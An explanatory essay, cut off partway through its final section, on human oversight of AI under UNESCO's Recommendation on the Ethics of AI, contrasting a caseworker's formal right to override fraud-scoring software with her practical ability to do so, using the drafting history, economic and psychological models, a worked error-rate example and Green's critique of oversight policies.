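# Human oversight under UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI: the formal right to refuse and the practical ability to refuse

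## What UNESCO's Recommendation says about human oversight

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system and intervene when it goes wrong. Suppose a benefits office uses software to score each claim for fraud risk and recommend paying or stopping the benefit. A caseworker checks the recommendations, and the office's rules allow her to reject any of them. She has 90 claims to close in a working day, or about five minutes for each. The screen shows a score but no reasons. Accepting a recommendation takes one click, while rejecting it requires her to write a justification and find a supervisor to sign it. One recommendation looks wrong to her, but she accepts it anyway.

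The hypothetical caseworker has a formal oversight right, meaning that a law, contract or job description gives her the power to override, stop or decline an AI system. She lacks the practical ability to refuse, which means having the time, information, means, authority and protection to use that power when it matters. Her office therefore has nominal oversight, which exists on paper but has little or no effect on decisions. The distinction matters because the office can cite her right as proof of human control whether or not she can ever use it.

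The caseworker is the overseer, the person whose job is to check the system's outputs or operation. The claimant is the affected person, the one the system's decision is about. To override an output is to replace or disregard it in a particular case, and the override rate is the share of outputs that overseers change or reject. An overseer is "in the loop" if each output needs a person's approval, as in the caseworker's job, and "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Overseers in either position are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The caseworker doubted the output on the claim that looked wrong but accepted it anyway, so a course on automation bias would not have helped her.

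"Refusing an AI system" can also mean different things, depending on who refuses:

- The overseer refuses by rejecting an output or stopping the system.
- The affected person refuses by declining to deal with the system, or by asking for a human being to decide.
- The institution or the state refuses by not adopting a system, by giving it up or by banning a use of it. To give up a system already in use it needs fallback capacity: the staff, skills, records and contracts to do the work without it.

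One of these refusals can be possible where another is not. For example, an office may let its caseworkers override individual outputs but have no way to operate without the software.

### The Recommendation and its legal weight

The United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO) has 193 member states. Its highest governing body, the General Conference, adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) ("the Recommendation") on 23 November 2021, and the printed edition followed a year later. AlgorithmWatch, in *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021), called the Recommendation the first truly global framework on AI.

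The Recommendation is not a treaty, and norms in such a text need no ratification, according to UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), a working document for the drafters. UNESCO invites its member states to apply the norms and to report on their actions, generally every four years. The preamble recommends that states apply the provisions "on a voluntary basis", a phrase that came from Russia, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021). Several other delegations thought the phrase stated the obvious but accepted it. In *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021), the news agency IPS also highlighted the word "voluntary" and observed that UNESCO's members include countries known to use AI for the kind of surveillance that the text rejects.

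A voluntary text can still influence governments. In *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (April 2021), Global Partners Digital, a human rights group that followed the negotiations, expected many governments to look to soft law for guidance because there was no global treaty on AI and no prospect of one soon. The group added that the European Union and the Council of Europe were also drafting rules, but only a global forum was open to every state.

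UNESCO addresses the Recommendation to member states, both as users of AI and as lawmakers (paragraph 4). The Recommendation also gives ethical guidance to "AI actors", which covers the provider (the organisation that supplies a system), the deployer (the organisation that uses it), and individual programmers and end-users.

### Who answers for the decision

The principle of "human oversight and determination" occupies two short paragraphs. In paragraph 35, UNESCO asks member states to ensure that it is always possible to attribute ethical and legal responsibility, at any stage of a system's life, to physical persons or existing legal entities. The next sentence begins "Human oversight refers thus", and extends the term from oversight by individuals to "inclusive public oversight, as appropriate". The word "thus" shows that UNESCO derives oversight from the need for someone to be accountable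 for the outcome. An engineer would more likely have started from the need for someone to catch errors, and would then have had to ask whether that person was able to catch them.

Paragraph 62 covers public oversight in more detail. States that acquire AI for sensitive uses such as policing, welfare, employment and health care should have data protection authorities, sectoral regulators or other public bodies monitor its social and economic effects. For the benefits office, this monitoring could matter more than anything the caseworker does, because a regulator can see a pattern across thousands of claims.

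Under paragraph 36, people may choose to rely on AI because it is effective, but only humans can decide to give up control, and only in limited contexts. An AI system "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". Life and death decisions should not go to AI systems "as a rule", which allows for exceptions but names none. The paragraph treats humans as one group, but the people who decide to rely on a system are often not the people who must check it. In the benefits office, a director chose the software and set the daily quota, while the caseworker signs each result. Because a human decided to cede control and humans remain responsible, the office can claim to comply with paragraph 36 as it stands.

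Paragraph 68 applies the same idea to legislation. States should take into account that ultimate responsibility must always lie with natural or legal persons, and that AI systems should not have legal personality. The rapporteur's UNESCO report describes a strong consensus for keeping this provision as a way to uphold human oversight, although Japan warned against closing off a question that might become relevant later. The provision prevents a company from blaming the AI system, but does little to stop it from blaming the employee who used it.

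Under paragraph 42, responsibility and liability for decisions based in any way on an AI system should always fall to AI actors "corresponding to their role in the life cycle" of the system. The definition of AI actors includes end-users, so the caseworker seems to be one. Her lawyer could argue that she played a small part and should bear a small share, and the office's lawyer could reply that she made the final decision. UNESCO does not say how much control a person must have had to be held responsible.

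### Which decisions people must make

Paragraph 26 is stronger than paragraph 36 because it omits the qualifier "as a rule". Where the effects of a decision are "irreversible or difficult to reverse", or where lives may be at stake, "final human determination should apply". Under paragraph 123(e), states should ensure that humans always take the final decision on diagnosis and treatment in health care, though AI systems may assist. Under paragraph 63, courts that use AI need safeguards for judicial independence and the principle of human oversight, and states should "enhance the capacity of the judiciary" to make decisions related to AI. Judges are the only overseers whose competence UNESCO singles out in this way.

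Paragraph 26 leaves open what counts as hard to reverse and what counts as a human determination. An office can repay a benefit it wrongly stopped, but it cannot undo an eviction that followed from the missing rent, and the paragraph contains no test for whether to judge reversibility by the payment or the eviction. A doctor who reads a scan and forms a view before consulting the software has plainly determined the diagnosis, but a caseworker who clicks "accept" on her sixtieth file of the day has also, in form, made the final decision.

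UNESCO comes closest to addressing the practical ability to refuse in paragraph 51, where it asks states, companies and civil society to investigate the sociological and psychological effects of AI-based recommendations on people's "decision-making autonomy". That would include research on automation bias. The request shows that the negotiators knew an AI recommendation can influence the person who is supposed to judge it. But UNESCO only requests research here, and no provision makes the use of human oversight conditional on the results.

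### What the text offers each kind of refuser

The Recommendation offers overseers little protection. Paragraph 43 includes "whistle-blowers' protection" among the mechanisms that should ensure accountability for AI systems. A caseworker who told a regulator that her office's software was cutting off entitled claimants could claim this protection if her country had enacted it. But overriding an output is ordinary work and discloses nothing to anyone. If a caseworker overrides outputs twice as often as her colleagues and her manager marks her down as slow, most people would probably not consider her a whistle-blower.

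Under paragraph 38 of UNESCO's Recommendation, people should know when a decision is based on AI. If the decision affects their rights and freedoms, they should also be able to learn the reasons and put their case to a designated employee who is "able to review and correct the decision". The word "able" goes beyond formal permission, because a reviewer who could not see the file or change the result would not meet the description. Under paragraph 127, states should ensure that users can easily tell whether they are dealing with a living being or an AI system that imitates one, and that they "can effectively refuse such interaction and request human intervention". This is the only place where the Recommendation pairs "refuse" with a word, "effectively", about whether the refusal works.

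Paragraph 127 applies more narrowly than it seems to when quoted alone. It is one of the provisions on human-robot interaction in the chapter on health and social well-being, and it covers systems that imitate humans or animals. A claimant could rely on it when dealing with a chatbot at the benefits office, but not when fraud software scores their file in the background, because there is no interaction to refuse. The claimant may not even know that the software exists unless the office follows paragraph 38. Paragraph 127 also lets users only "request" a human and sets no time limit for providing one.

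Two other provisions bear on the consequences of refusing. Paragraph 20 says that the "optional use of AI systems" should not be restricted. Paragraph 123(d), on health data, asks for informed consent "without preventing access to health care", so a patient who refuses should still be treated. The Recommendation has no equivalent for welfare, schooling or work, where refusing the system may mean losing the service.

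The Recommendation is bluntest about refusal when it addresses institutions and states. Paragraph 1 describes its approach as giving societies "a basis to accept or reject AI technologies". Under paragraph 57, member states and public authorities should assess whether adopting AI is appropriate at all, for existing as well as proposed systems. If adoption would violate the state's human rights obligations, they should "prohibit its use". Paragraph 26 explicitly rules out social scoring and mass surveillance. Paragraph 86, in the environmental chapter, calls for evidence that an AI application will have its intended effect, or that the safeguards around it can justify its use. If no one can supply that evidence, precaution should prevail. Human oversight is a common safeguard, so a government that applied this test outside the environmental field would have to show that its overseers actually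 correct errors. UNESCO does not draw that conclusion or discuss how an authority that has let its manual procedures lapse would carry out a prohibition.

### What changed between the drafts

In March 2020, UNESCO's Director-General appointed 24 independent experts to draft the Recommendation, and they completed UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020) by 15 May. A public consultation that summer drew more than 50,000 comments, and the experts responded with UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), dated 7 September. Forty-eight member states then sent written comments. Delegates negotiated online between April and June 2021, at one stage working through more than 300 amendments in about 40 hours. The version they approved on 25 June, UNESCO (2021), already has the oversight paragraphs in essentially their final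 form.

| Subject | May 2020 | September 2020 | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributing responsibility (now paragraph 35) | "should always be possible" | "must always be possible" | Member states "should ensure" that it is always possible, including in cases of remedy |
| Oversight beyond the individual (now 35) | "public oversight" | "public oversight, as appropriate" | "inclusive public oversight, as appropriate" |
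| Reliance on AI (now 36) | Humans "would have to share control" | Humans "would have to rely" on AI | Humans "would choose to rely" on AI |
| What AI cannot replace (now 36) | "ultimate human responsibility" | Adds "and accountability" | Unchanged from September |
| Life and death decisions (26 and 36) | No provision | Final human determination (26) | Final human determination (26); as a rule, not ceded to AI (36) |
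| Decisions that are hard to reverse (26) | No provision | No provision | Final human determination |

The most telling edit is in paragraph 36. In both 2020 versions, people would sometimes "have to" rely on AI; in the adopted text, they "choose" to. The rapporteur's report records no debate over the phrase, so any explanation of the change is guesswork. The new wording presents reliance as voluntary, and therefore as something people can withdraw. This is a better norm for governments, but it describes the caseworker's daily work less accurately than the earlier wording did.

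Changing "must" to "should" weakened paragraph 35, but the final version is stronger in that it names member states as the ones who should act, while the earlier sentence named no one. Adding "inclusive" to public oversight probably matters less, because the text does not define the word.

Paragraph 26 changed late in the drafting. In April 2021 GPD was still quoting a draft that confined final human determination to life and death decisions. It called this very narrow and gave criminal sentencing as an example of what was left out. By 25 June the paragraph also covered decisions that are hard to reverse. *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), GPD's second piece under that title, published on 3 August, still argued that human determination and oversight should apply wherever an AI decision may have legal effects or serious human rights implications. It quotes the sentence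 on life and death in paragraph 36 but omits the wider clause in paragraph 26, so it somewhat understates what the negotiators had conceded. Its objection still holds, because stopping a benefit has legal effects at once, and an office could still classify that decision as reversible.

Most of the provisions that help someone refuse were added after UNESCO's draft of September 2020. That draft did not provide for a staff member who could review and correct a decision, and it had no whistle-blower clause, no instruction to prohibit systems that violate rights, and no request for research on decision-making autonomy. It let users identify an AI system but not refuse it. Governments strengthened the experts' draft on these points, though they often weaken such drafts.

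Negotiators removed the word "right" from some passages of the Recommendation. The September 2020 draft gave people "the right to be aware" that a decision rested on an algorithm and required states to protect "the right of users" to identify an AI system. Some delegations wanted to keep to the rights listed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the UNESCO rapporteur notes a consensus to drop the terminology of rights for access to information and for being informed about algorithmic processing. AlgorithmWatch later praised "the rights assigned to those affected by AI systems", although the negotiators had deliberately taken that term out of some of the relevant passages. The whistle-blower clause stayed in, despite objections from Russia and Iran that their legislation had no such category, which would make the provision meaningless there.

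### What is missing, and the case for leaving it out

The Recommendation gives individual overseers no right that a court could enforce, because a voluntary text addressed to states cannot do so. It could still have set standards for an overseer's time, workload, training or protection from reprisal. It sets none, though it repeatedly mentions responsibility and accountability. Apart from the passage on judges, the closest it comes to training for overseers is an offer in paragraph 131(a) to help states train officials in ethical impact assessment, which is a different job from oversight.

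At the start of the drafting process, UNESCO's working document of April 2020 pointed out that human control at all times may not be possible, and that this "requires establishment of necessary and sufficient conditions for such control". No such conditions appear in the May version, the September draft or the adopted text. The working document also suggested ethics officers with the power to veto projects, but the May version did not include the veto. Paragraph 58 of the adopted text contains only encouragement to consider appointing an independent AI ethics officer to oversee assessments, audits and monitoring.

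The best defence of the omission is that a framework text should leave such detail to national law. UNESCO's members have very different labour laws, courts and civil services, and no single figure for cases per day could suit both a radiologist in Seoul and a benefits clerk in Lima. In the preamble, UNESCO asks states to take whatever legislative measures may be required, and it has since added assessment tools and guidelines for courts. Under paragraph 140, the Recommendation is also to be understood as a whole. Read together, its provisions on a reviewer who is "able" to correct a decision, protection for whistle-blowers and a user who can "effectively" refuse do point towards practical ability, and a government that took them seriously would have to check how many cases its reviewers handle.

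This defence justifies leaving out numbers, but it is weaker as a justification for leaving out a principle. One sentence saying that overseers should have adequate time, information, training and protection would have suited a framework text, and the Recommendation is detailed elsewhere. It has provisions on digital training for artists (paragraph 96) and on the use of AI by museums and archives (paragraph 100). In April 2021 GPD estimated that the draft contained around 100 detailed policy recommendations, and complained that important ones, including human oversight, were getting lost among peripheral matters.

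Of the three helpful paragraphs, only paragraph 43 applies to the overseer, and mainly as someone who reports wrongdoing. Paragraph 38 provides for a reviewer, but only after the affected person has learned of the decision and made a submission. Paragraph 127 protects users who are conversing with a machine. A state could implement all three in good faith and still leave the caseworker with 90 claims, a score without reasons and the need to find a supervisor.

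## What a person needs in order to refuse an AI system's output

The caseworker's permission to reject a recommendation is what lawyers call a power, the ability to change by choice what other people must or may do. For example, someone who receives an offer to sell her a used car can post a letter of acceptance, which obliges the seller to hand over the car and her to pay for it. Likewise, when the caseworker rejects a recommendation to stop a benefit, the office must keep paying it.

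Ability depends on the person and her circumstances. A buyer who was too ill to post her acceptance before an offer on a car lapsed had the power to accept it but was unable to use that power. Likewise, a caseworker keeps her power to override an AI system's output however many claims she has to close, though the workload may leave her unable to use it. A power also differs from a permission. A purchasing officer whose boss has told her to sign nothing this month can still bind the company with her signature, though she may be disciplined for it. Similarly, if a manager tells a caseworker to keep overrides under 2%, her next override still takes effect, but she may be penalized for it.

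Economists draw a related line. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their model a subordinate investigates possible projects and recommends one, and a boss can always overrule him. The boss discovers the best project with probability *E*, at a cost *g(E)* that climbs steeply as *E* rises. If she is informed, she picks the project she prefers. If she is not, she accepts the recommendation, because a project chosen blindly could be much worse. Her expected payoff is

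*E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)*

where *B* is the value of her best project, *e* is the chance that the subordinate is informed, and *α* is the share of *B* she can expect from the project he likes best. A little more investigation is therefore worth *B(1 − eα)* to her for each unit of *E*. If *eα* is 0.95, checking is worth a twentieth of what it would be if the recommendations were worthless.

If the software takes the subordinate's place and the caseworker takes the boss's, the model predicts that she will check less as the software improves. Overload has the same effect because each check takes more effort, and Aghion and Tirole also list urgency as something that shifts real authority to subordinates. In this model, rubber-stamping is a sensible response to having too little information and doesn't require laziness or bias. The caseworker's position is probably worse than the boss's, because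 the boss bears the loss from a bad project while the claimant bears most of the loss from a bad decision.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues from psychology, law, philosophy and computer science tried to specify what the ability consists of. They took the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and proposed that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

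**Causal power** means that she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. She lacks it if the stop button does not work or if her workplace ignores her objections by default. Sterz and colleagues call such options pseudo-options and distinguish them from options that are real but unattractive. The caseworker's override is real but tedious if her supervisor signs any reasonable request, and a pseudo-option if the supervisor never signs, even though the written rules are the same in both cases.

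**Epistemic access** means that the person overseeing the system knows enough, though not everything, about her situation to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it. For example, a caseworker who sees only a fraud score of 82 cannot tell whether it reflects undeclared income or a misspelt address. She may also not know whether rejecting the score restarts the payment or just returns the claim to a queue.

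**Self-control** means that the overseer can choose any of the actions open to her and carry it out. She can lose it through no personal failing, because a job such as overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles can be so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Severe lack of sleep can have the same effect.

**Fitting intentions** means that the person overseeing the system wants to reduce its risks while giving proper weight to other interests. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Such a person may fully meet the other three conditions. A milder case is a human resources manager who must both prevent unfairness in hiring and invite only the candidates who look best on paper.

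On this account, a person who meets all of the first three conditions is morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. If the caseworker lacked epistemic access, then she was not morally responsible for failing to prevent the error, even though her name is on the decision. Under UNESCO's principle of ultimate human responsibility, someone else would then have to be responsible, perhaps the director who chose the software and set the quota. Sterz and colleagues warn against treating their definition as a blueprint for legal responsibility, which varies between countries and areas of law.

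People also seem to feel less responsible when they have no meaningful choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on overseeing drones in which participants without such a choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally linked to a crash, than participants who had one. An organisation that removes the choice may therefore weaken the sense of responsibility it relies on.

The definition is vague about how much power or knowledge is "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues say this is deliberate, because a factory robot and an admissions tool have different requirements, and they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. But a regulator needs a threshold, and they leave open where to set it. The number of conditions is not fixed either. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' report on a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, uses all four in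 its executive summary, but one talk summary in the report combines control and power.

A more serious problem is that the definition has no clear place for fear. An overseer who doubts an output but expects punishment for rejecting it has power, knowledge and a clear head. The definition seems to leave only her intentions to blame, which puts her in the same category as the racist admissions officer, even though her intentions may be excellent. She lacks protection, which her employer can provide without changing anything about her.

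### Oversight as a job for several people

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) developed a framework from the discussions at the Dagstuhl seminar. It turns the four conditions into questions an organisation can ask about a particular workplace. Monitoring requires that the relevant information is available in time and that the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervention has two preconditions.

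Oversight capability covers the overseers' authority, skills, willingness to act, grasp of the situation and coordination with colleagues. Intervention feasibility is whether an intervention is available and practical at that moment, given the effort, the cost, the urgency, the risk of intervening wrongly and how often the overseer has to intervene. The caseworker may be fully capable of rejecting a recommendation, and rejecting one a day may be feasible. But if each rejection takes 15 minutes of writing and looking for a supervisor, 30 rejections would take seven and a half hours, her whole working day.

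Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into at least three layers:

- In the real-time layer, people correct or halt single outputs, as a radiologist does when she fixes an AI-generated report on one patient.
- In the systemic layer, people look at many outputs together and then retrain the system or redesign the task. A developer who notices that accuracy is drifting works here.
- In the compliance layer, people enforce legal and contractual duties. A hospital's compliance officer might use patient reports to require retraining.

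Some errors show up only across many files, such as when the fraud software flags claimants of one nationality twice as often as others. An analyst who finds such an error can fix with one change what caseworkers would need hundreds of overrides to correct. However, more layers of oversight create more chances for each person to assume that someone else is checking. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template for documenting oversight to a hiring system, they found this risk even though it had only two designated overseers. They also applied the template to air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. Such exercises can expose gaps in a plan, but they do not measure whether overseers catch more errors.

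Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, divide the field differently, into "control" and "oversight". Control consists of operational measures that prevent failures before or during a system's use. Oversight happens afterwards or at the level of policy and governance, and it detects failures, remedies them or creates incentives to avoid them. It can prevent harm only if it leads to some form of control. In these terms, a caseworker who rejects a recommendation before the payment stops is exercising control, and an auditor who finds the mistake a month later is doing oversight.

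UNESCO's term covers both auditors and people who can stop a wrong decision before it takes effect. A government could therefore cite its auditors as evidence of human oversight even if it has nobody in the second role. Manheim and Homewood acknowledge that the two roles are not always easy to tell apart. A production line with human quality control at the end can count as one system with a person inside it, or as an automated system with a person overseeing it. They ask organisations to state which risk each person is there to address and why the arrangement should work. They also hold that some systems cannot be meaningfully supervised, so a deployer has to argue that its supervision is sufficient and cannot simply point to a human in the loop.

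### Technical, organisational and temporal conditions

Sterz and colleagues group the factors that help or hinder an overseer under system design, the individual and the environment. A slightly different grouping makes it easier to see who has to act.

| Kind of condition | What the overseer needs | What the caseworker lacks | Who can usually supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | A control that works, and enough information about the output to judge it | Reasons for the score | Mainly the provider |
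| Organisational | Authority, training, a bearable job and protection from reprisal | Authority to reject without a supervisor's signature | The deployer |
| Temporal | Enough time for each case, and enough time before the harm sets in | More than five minutes per claim | Both |

A stop button is often too blunt. If the caseworker's only option were to switch off the software for the whole office, she would be unlikely to do it over one doubtful claim. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) recommends interventions that leave the system able to resume its work. It treats intervention as an exception, on the grounds that if people had to step in at every cycle, replacing or reconfiguring the system would make more sense.

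Design choices also involve trade-offs. Software that selects doubtful outputs for review gives the overseer fewer cases and more time for each, but she never sees the errors it misses. A system that has her form a view before it shows its score may keep the score from swaying her judgement, but this takes longer, and Sterz and colleagues note that people like such systems less.

Job design is one of the organisational conditions for being able to refuse an AI system's output. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about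 looking for the system's known weaknesses, settling borderline cases, and concentrating on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade.

There is no reason to expect the errors to be in the easy tests, though the preference for them is understandable. Faas and colleagues argue that good job design sustains the attention and motivation that oversight depends on. The workshops support this as an account of how the work feels, but they were meant to generate design ideas, so they are weak evidence about how many errors people would catch in a better-designed job.

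### The time available

An intervention prevents irreversible harm only if

*time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible*

with both sides counted from the moment the system goes wrong. Safety engineers use a similar quantity for the right-hand side. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a definition from an association of industrial equipment users, covers the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not operate. The accompanying note adds that a safety system should respond quickly enough under worst-case conditions. By that standard, an overseer who is fast enough on average is not fast enough.

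Suppose the fraud software stops a benefit at 9 a.m. on Monday, and the claimant will lose her home unless the money arrives by 9 a.m. on Friday. The file waits two days in the caseworker's queue. The caseworker needs ten minutes to see that the decision is wrong, her supervisor takes a day to sign, and the payment system takes another day to release the money. It arrives at 9:10 a.m. on Friday, ten minutes too late. Training the caseworker to decide in five minutes would still leave the payment late, but letting her reject the output without a signature would save the claimant's home.

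The time available to refuse an output depends on which harm one counts, and paragraph 26 of UNESCO's Recommendation leaves that open. Here the office has four days if the harm is the eviction, and months if it is only the missed payment. Manheim and Homewood give examples of both extremes. A bank can sometimes reverse a fraudulent transfer afterwards, while a car's fuel injection runs too fast for anyone to supervise in real time. Sterz and colleagues add that an overseer who has only a split second to override a system may have no causal power at all.

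Adding up the time for each step can overstate the total time needed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, describes intervention as a sequence of detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening, but notes that the steps may overlap. An automatic limit can halt a system before anyone understands the fault. The office could, for example, hold every decision to stop a benefit for five working days, which would move the deadline without making the caseworker any faster. The same analysis notes that late intervention may prevent further damage without undoing earlier consequences. Intervening before harm becomes irreversible is therefore a minimum, because a claimant who gets her money on Thursday night has still spent four days without it.

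Time also limits how many claims the caseworker can check. She has 450 minutes a day for 90 claims. If a proper check takes twelve and a half minutes, she can check at most 36 claims, or 40%, and only if she passes the other 54 unread.

### Why a blamed overseer rarely refuses

An overseer with enough time and information may still have good reasons to go along with the system. Suppose she thinks an output is wrong with probability *p*. Overriding costs her some effort *c* whatever happens, and blame *b* if the override turns out to be a mistake. Following the system costs her blame *f* if the system turns out to be wrong. If she considers only her own interests, she overrides when

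*c + (1 − p)·b < p·f*

If nobody ever blames her for following the system, *f* is zero and so is the right-hand side. The left-hand side is always positive because the paperwork takes effort, so she will never override, even when she is certain that the output is wrong.

Most people also care about the claimant. Let *m* be the value the overseer places on correcting a wrong decision. She then overrides when *p* is greater than *(c + b) / (b + f + m)*. With invented values of 1 for effort (*c*), 10 for blame over a wrong override (*b*), zero for blame over following the system (*f*) and 5 for *m*, she has to be more than 73% sure. Abolishing the paperwork, so that *c* is zero, lowers this only to 67%. Blaming her equally for both kinds of mistake lowers it to 44%, and blaming her for neither lowers it to 20%. An overseer who acts on a 20% suspicion will make many wrong overrides, so a lower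 threshold is not always better.

Overseers tend to be blamed more for a mistaken override than for an error they let through, because the override is easier to trace to them. It is recorded under their name with a stated reason, and it departs from the usual procedure. An error they let through looks like the system's and may never come to light. Sterz and colleagues hypothesize that overseers who must file a report after every override may hold back if they think they have no good explanation to put in it, though they also expect that having to explain a decision can make people more careful. The reporting requirement could well deter an overseer who has only a hunch and a score that came without reasons. Gaube and colleagues point to a related problem, productivity targets that reward quick acceptance.

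The asymmetry is not universal. Gaube and colleagues also note that organisations sometimes scapegoat overseers after a failure, so *f* can be large. But in routine work, the paperwork and slower pace probably matter more, because they affect the overseer the same day, while blame comes later and only for errors that someone discovers.

### An invented example with 10,000 decisions

A hypothetical example shows how these conditions combine. An office's software makes 10,000 decisions, of which 500 are wrong. The overseer has time to examine 40% of the decisions, including 200 of the wrong ones. She notices 100 of these errors, has the authority to correct 80, and is willing to correct 60 of those 80. She therefore stops 12% of the errors, and the other 440 go through.

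*0.40 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.12*

Each factor is conditional on the one before, so the 75% applies only to errors that she has examined, has noticed and has the authority to change. None of the four figures looks alarming by itself. The 50% is a placeholder, not one of the detection rates measured in experiments.

| Change to the example | Errors stopped | Share of the 500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 12% |
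| Time doubles, to 80% | 120 | 24% |
| Noticing doubles, to 100% | 120 | 24% |
| Authority rises to 100% | 75 | 15% |
| Willingness rises to 100% | 80 | 16% |
| All four factors reach 90% | 328 | 66% |
| Any one factor falls to zero | 0 | 0% |

Doubling any factor would double the number of errors stopped, but authority and willingness are already above 50% and cannot double. A law or job description that grants a formal right of oversight increases only authority. In this office, raising authority from zero to 80% of cases increases the number of errors stopped from zero to 60, and extending it to all cases stops only 15 more.

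Improving the software can prevent more errors from going through than improving the overseer can. If the error rate falls from 5% to 2.5% and nothing else changes, 220 errors go through instead of 440. Doubling the overseer's time instead would let 380 through. This favours the systemic layer, although the overseer might well become less attentive as errors get rarer, which both Aghion and Tirole's model and research on automation bias would predict.

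### Where the example breaks down

Each factor is conditional on the one before, so the 12% is correct however the factors are related. But changing one factor can change the others. For example, a manager could double the share of decisions examined by telling the overseer to spend half as long on each. If the overseer then noticed a quarter of the errors instead of half, she would still stop 60. To get the 120 in the table, the office would have to pay for more hours.

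Factors can also rise or fall together. An overseer who knows that her supervisor will refuse to sign has little reason to read the file closely, so a lack of authority can also make her less likely to notice errors. Giving her real authority could then stop more errors than the table shows, because she would also notice more of them.

The 40% figure also depends on her picking cases at random. If selection software put 80% of the errors among the cases she examines, she would stop 120 errors in the same amount of time. If she chose the pleasant cases, as some participants in the grading workshops liked to do, she might stop fewer than 60.

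A larger omission is that the overseer may also overturn correct decisions. The software gets 9,500 decisions right, and she examines 40% of them, or 3,800. Suppose she mistakenly doubts 5% of these, or 190, and has the same authority and willingness to act on her doubts as before. She then overturns 114 correct decisions while stopping 60 errors. The office ends up with 554 wrong decisions, compared with 500 without any review. To avoid adding errors overall, she could doubt at most about 2.6% of the correct decisions she examines.

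This count treats all errors as equal, which they rarely are. The review could be worthwhile at 554 errors if her correct overrides restore benefits to people who would otherwise lose their homes, and her wrong ones pay a few weeks' benefit to people who were not entitled to it. If her wrong overrides do the more serious harm, correcting only as many errors as she introduces would be a poor result.

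In the version with mistakes, the override rate is 174 in 10,000, or 1.7%, and an auditor who saw only that figure could not tell whether the overseer was doing good or harm. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) make a similar point in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, where they say that an office whose reviewers approve most outputs unchanged may have either a good system or a ceremonial review. They call nominal oversight "fictional human oversight" and propose testing reviewing power directly.

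Several of their measures correspond to factors in the example. The average review time per case shows whether the overseer has enough time. Planting known errors among the outputs shows how many she notices. Later analysis can show whether reviewers who objected could change the outcome. A reviewer who catches most of the planted errors may still miss kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

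## Arguments over whether oversight on paper helps or harms

Critics argue that requiring weak oversight by law can do more harm than good, even if the overseer stops some of a system's errors, because the requirement also changes what other people do. A city council may approve software it would have rejected if no caseworker were checking it, and the director who bought the software may blame the caseworker when it fails. Defenders reply that claimants and staff would be worse off with no right at all.

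### Green's survey of oversight policies

The most developed critique is *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* by Ben Green of the University of Michigan (Green, 2021), which reviewed 41 policy documents from around the world. These were 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings on American tools that score criminal defendants or reports of child neglect. Green sorted them by what they require of the human.

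| Approach | Documents | What the policy asks for | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Limits or safeguards where no person takes part | Token human involvement is enough to escape the rule |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | Freedom to depart from the output | People tend to override in the wrong cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | A reviewer who can disagree, understands the system and weighs other information | No document defines "meaningful", and explanations and training help too little |

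Green found the documents by searching recent legislation, academic literature and news coverage, so the counts are a better guide to the range of approaches than to how common each one is. The discretion group has 14 documents, including all ten on the American scoring tools.

Green concluded from this survey and from research on how people use algorithms that people cannot do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a score of how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green pointed out that a score has no use unless it is allowed to change sentences, in which case it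 needs to be good enough to do so. Similarly, Green thinks an agency that trusts an algorithm only if staff override it often should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

### Which of the premises are empirical

Green's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some government algorithms are so inaccurate, biased or rigid that using them without a safeguard would be unacceptable.
2. Oversight policies allow agencies to use these algorithms if a person oversees them.
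3. People cannot reliably correct the errors, the bias or the rigidity.
4. The requirement still reassures lawmakers and the public, and it moves blame from agency leaders and vendors to front-line staff.
5. A safeguard that lowers scrutiny without reducing harm should not be what makes a system permissible.
6. Governments should therefore stop relying on human oversight as their main protection.

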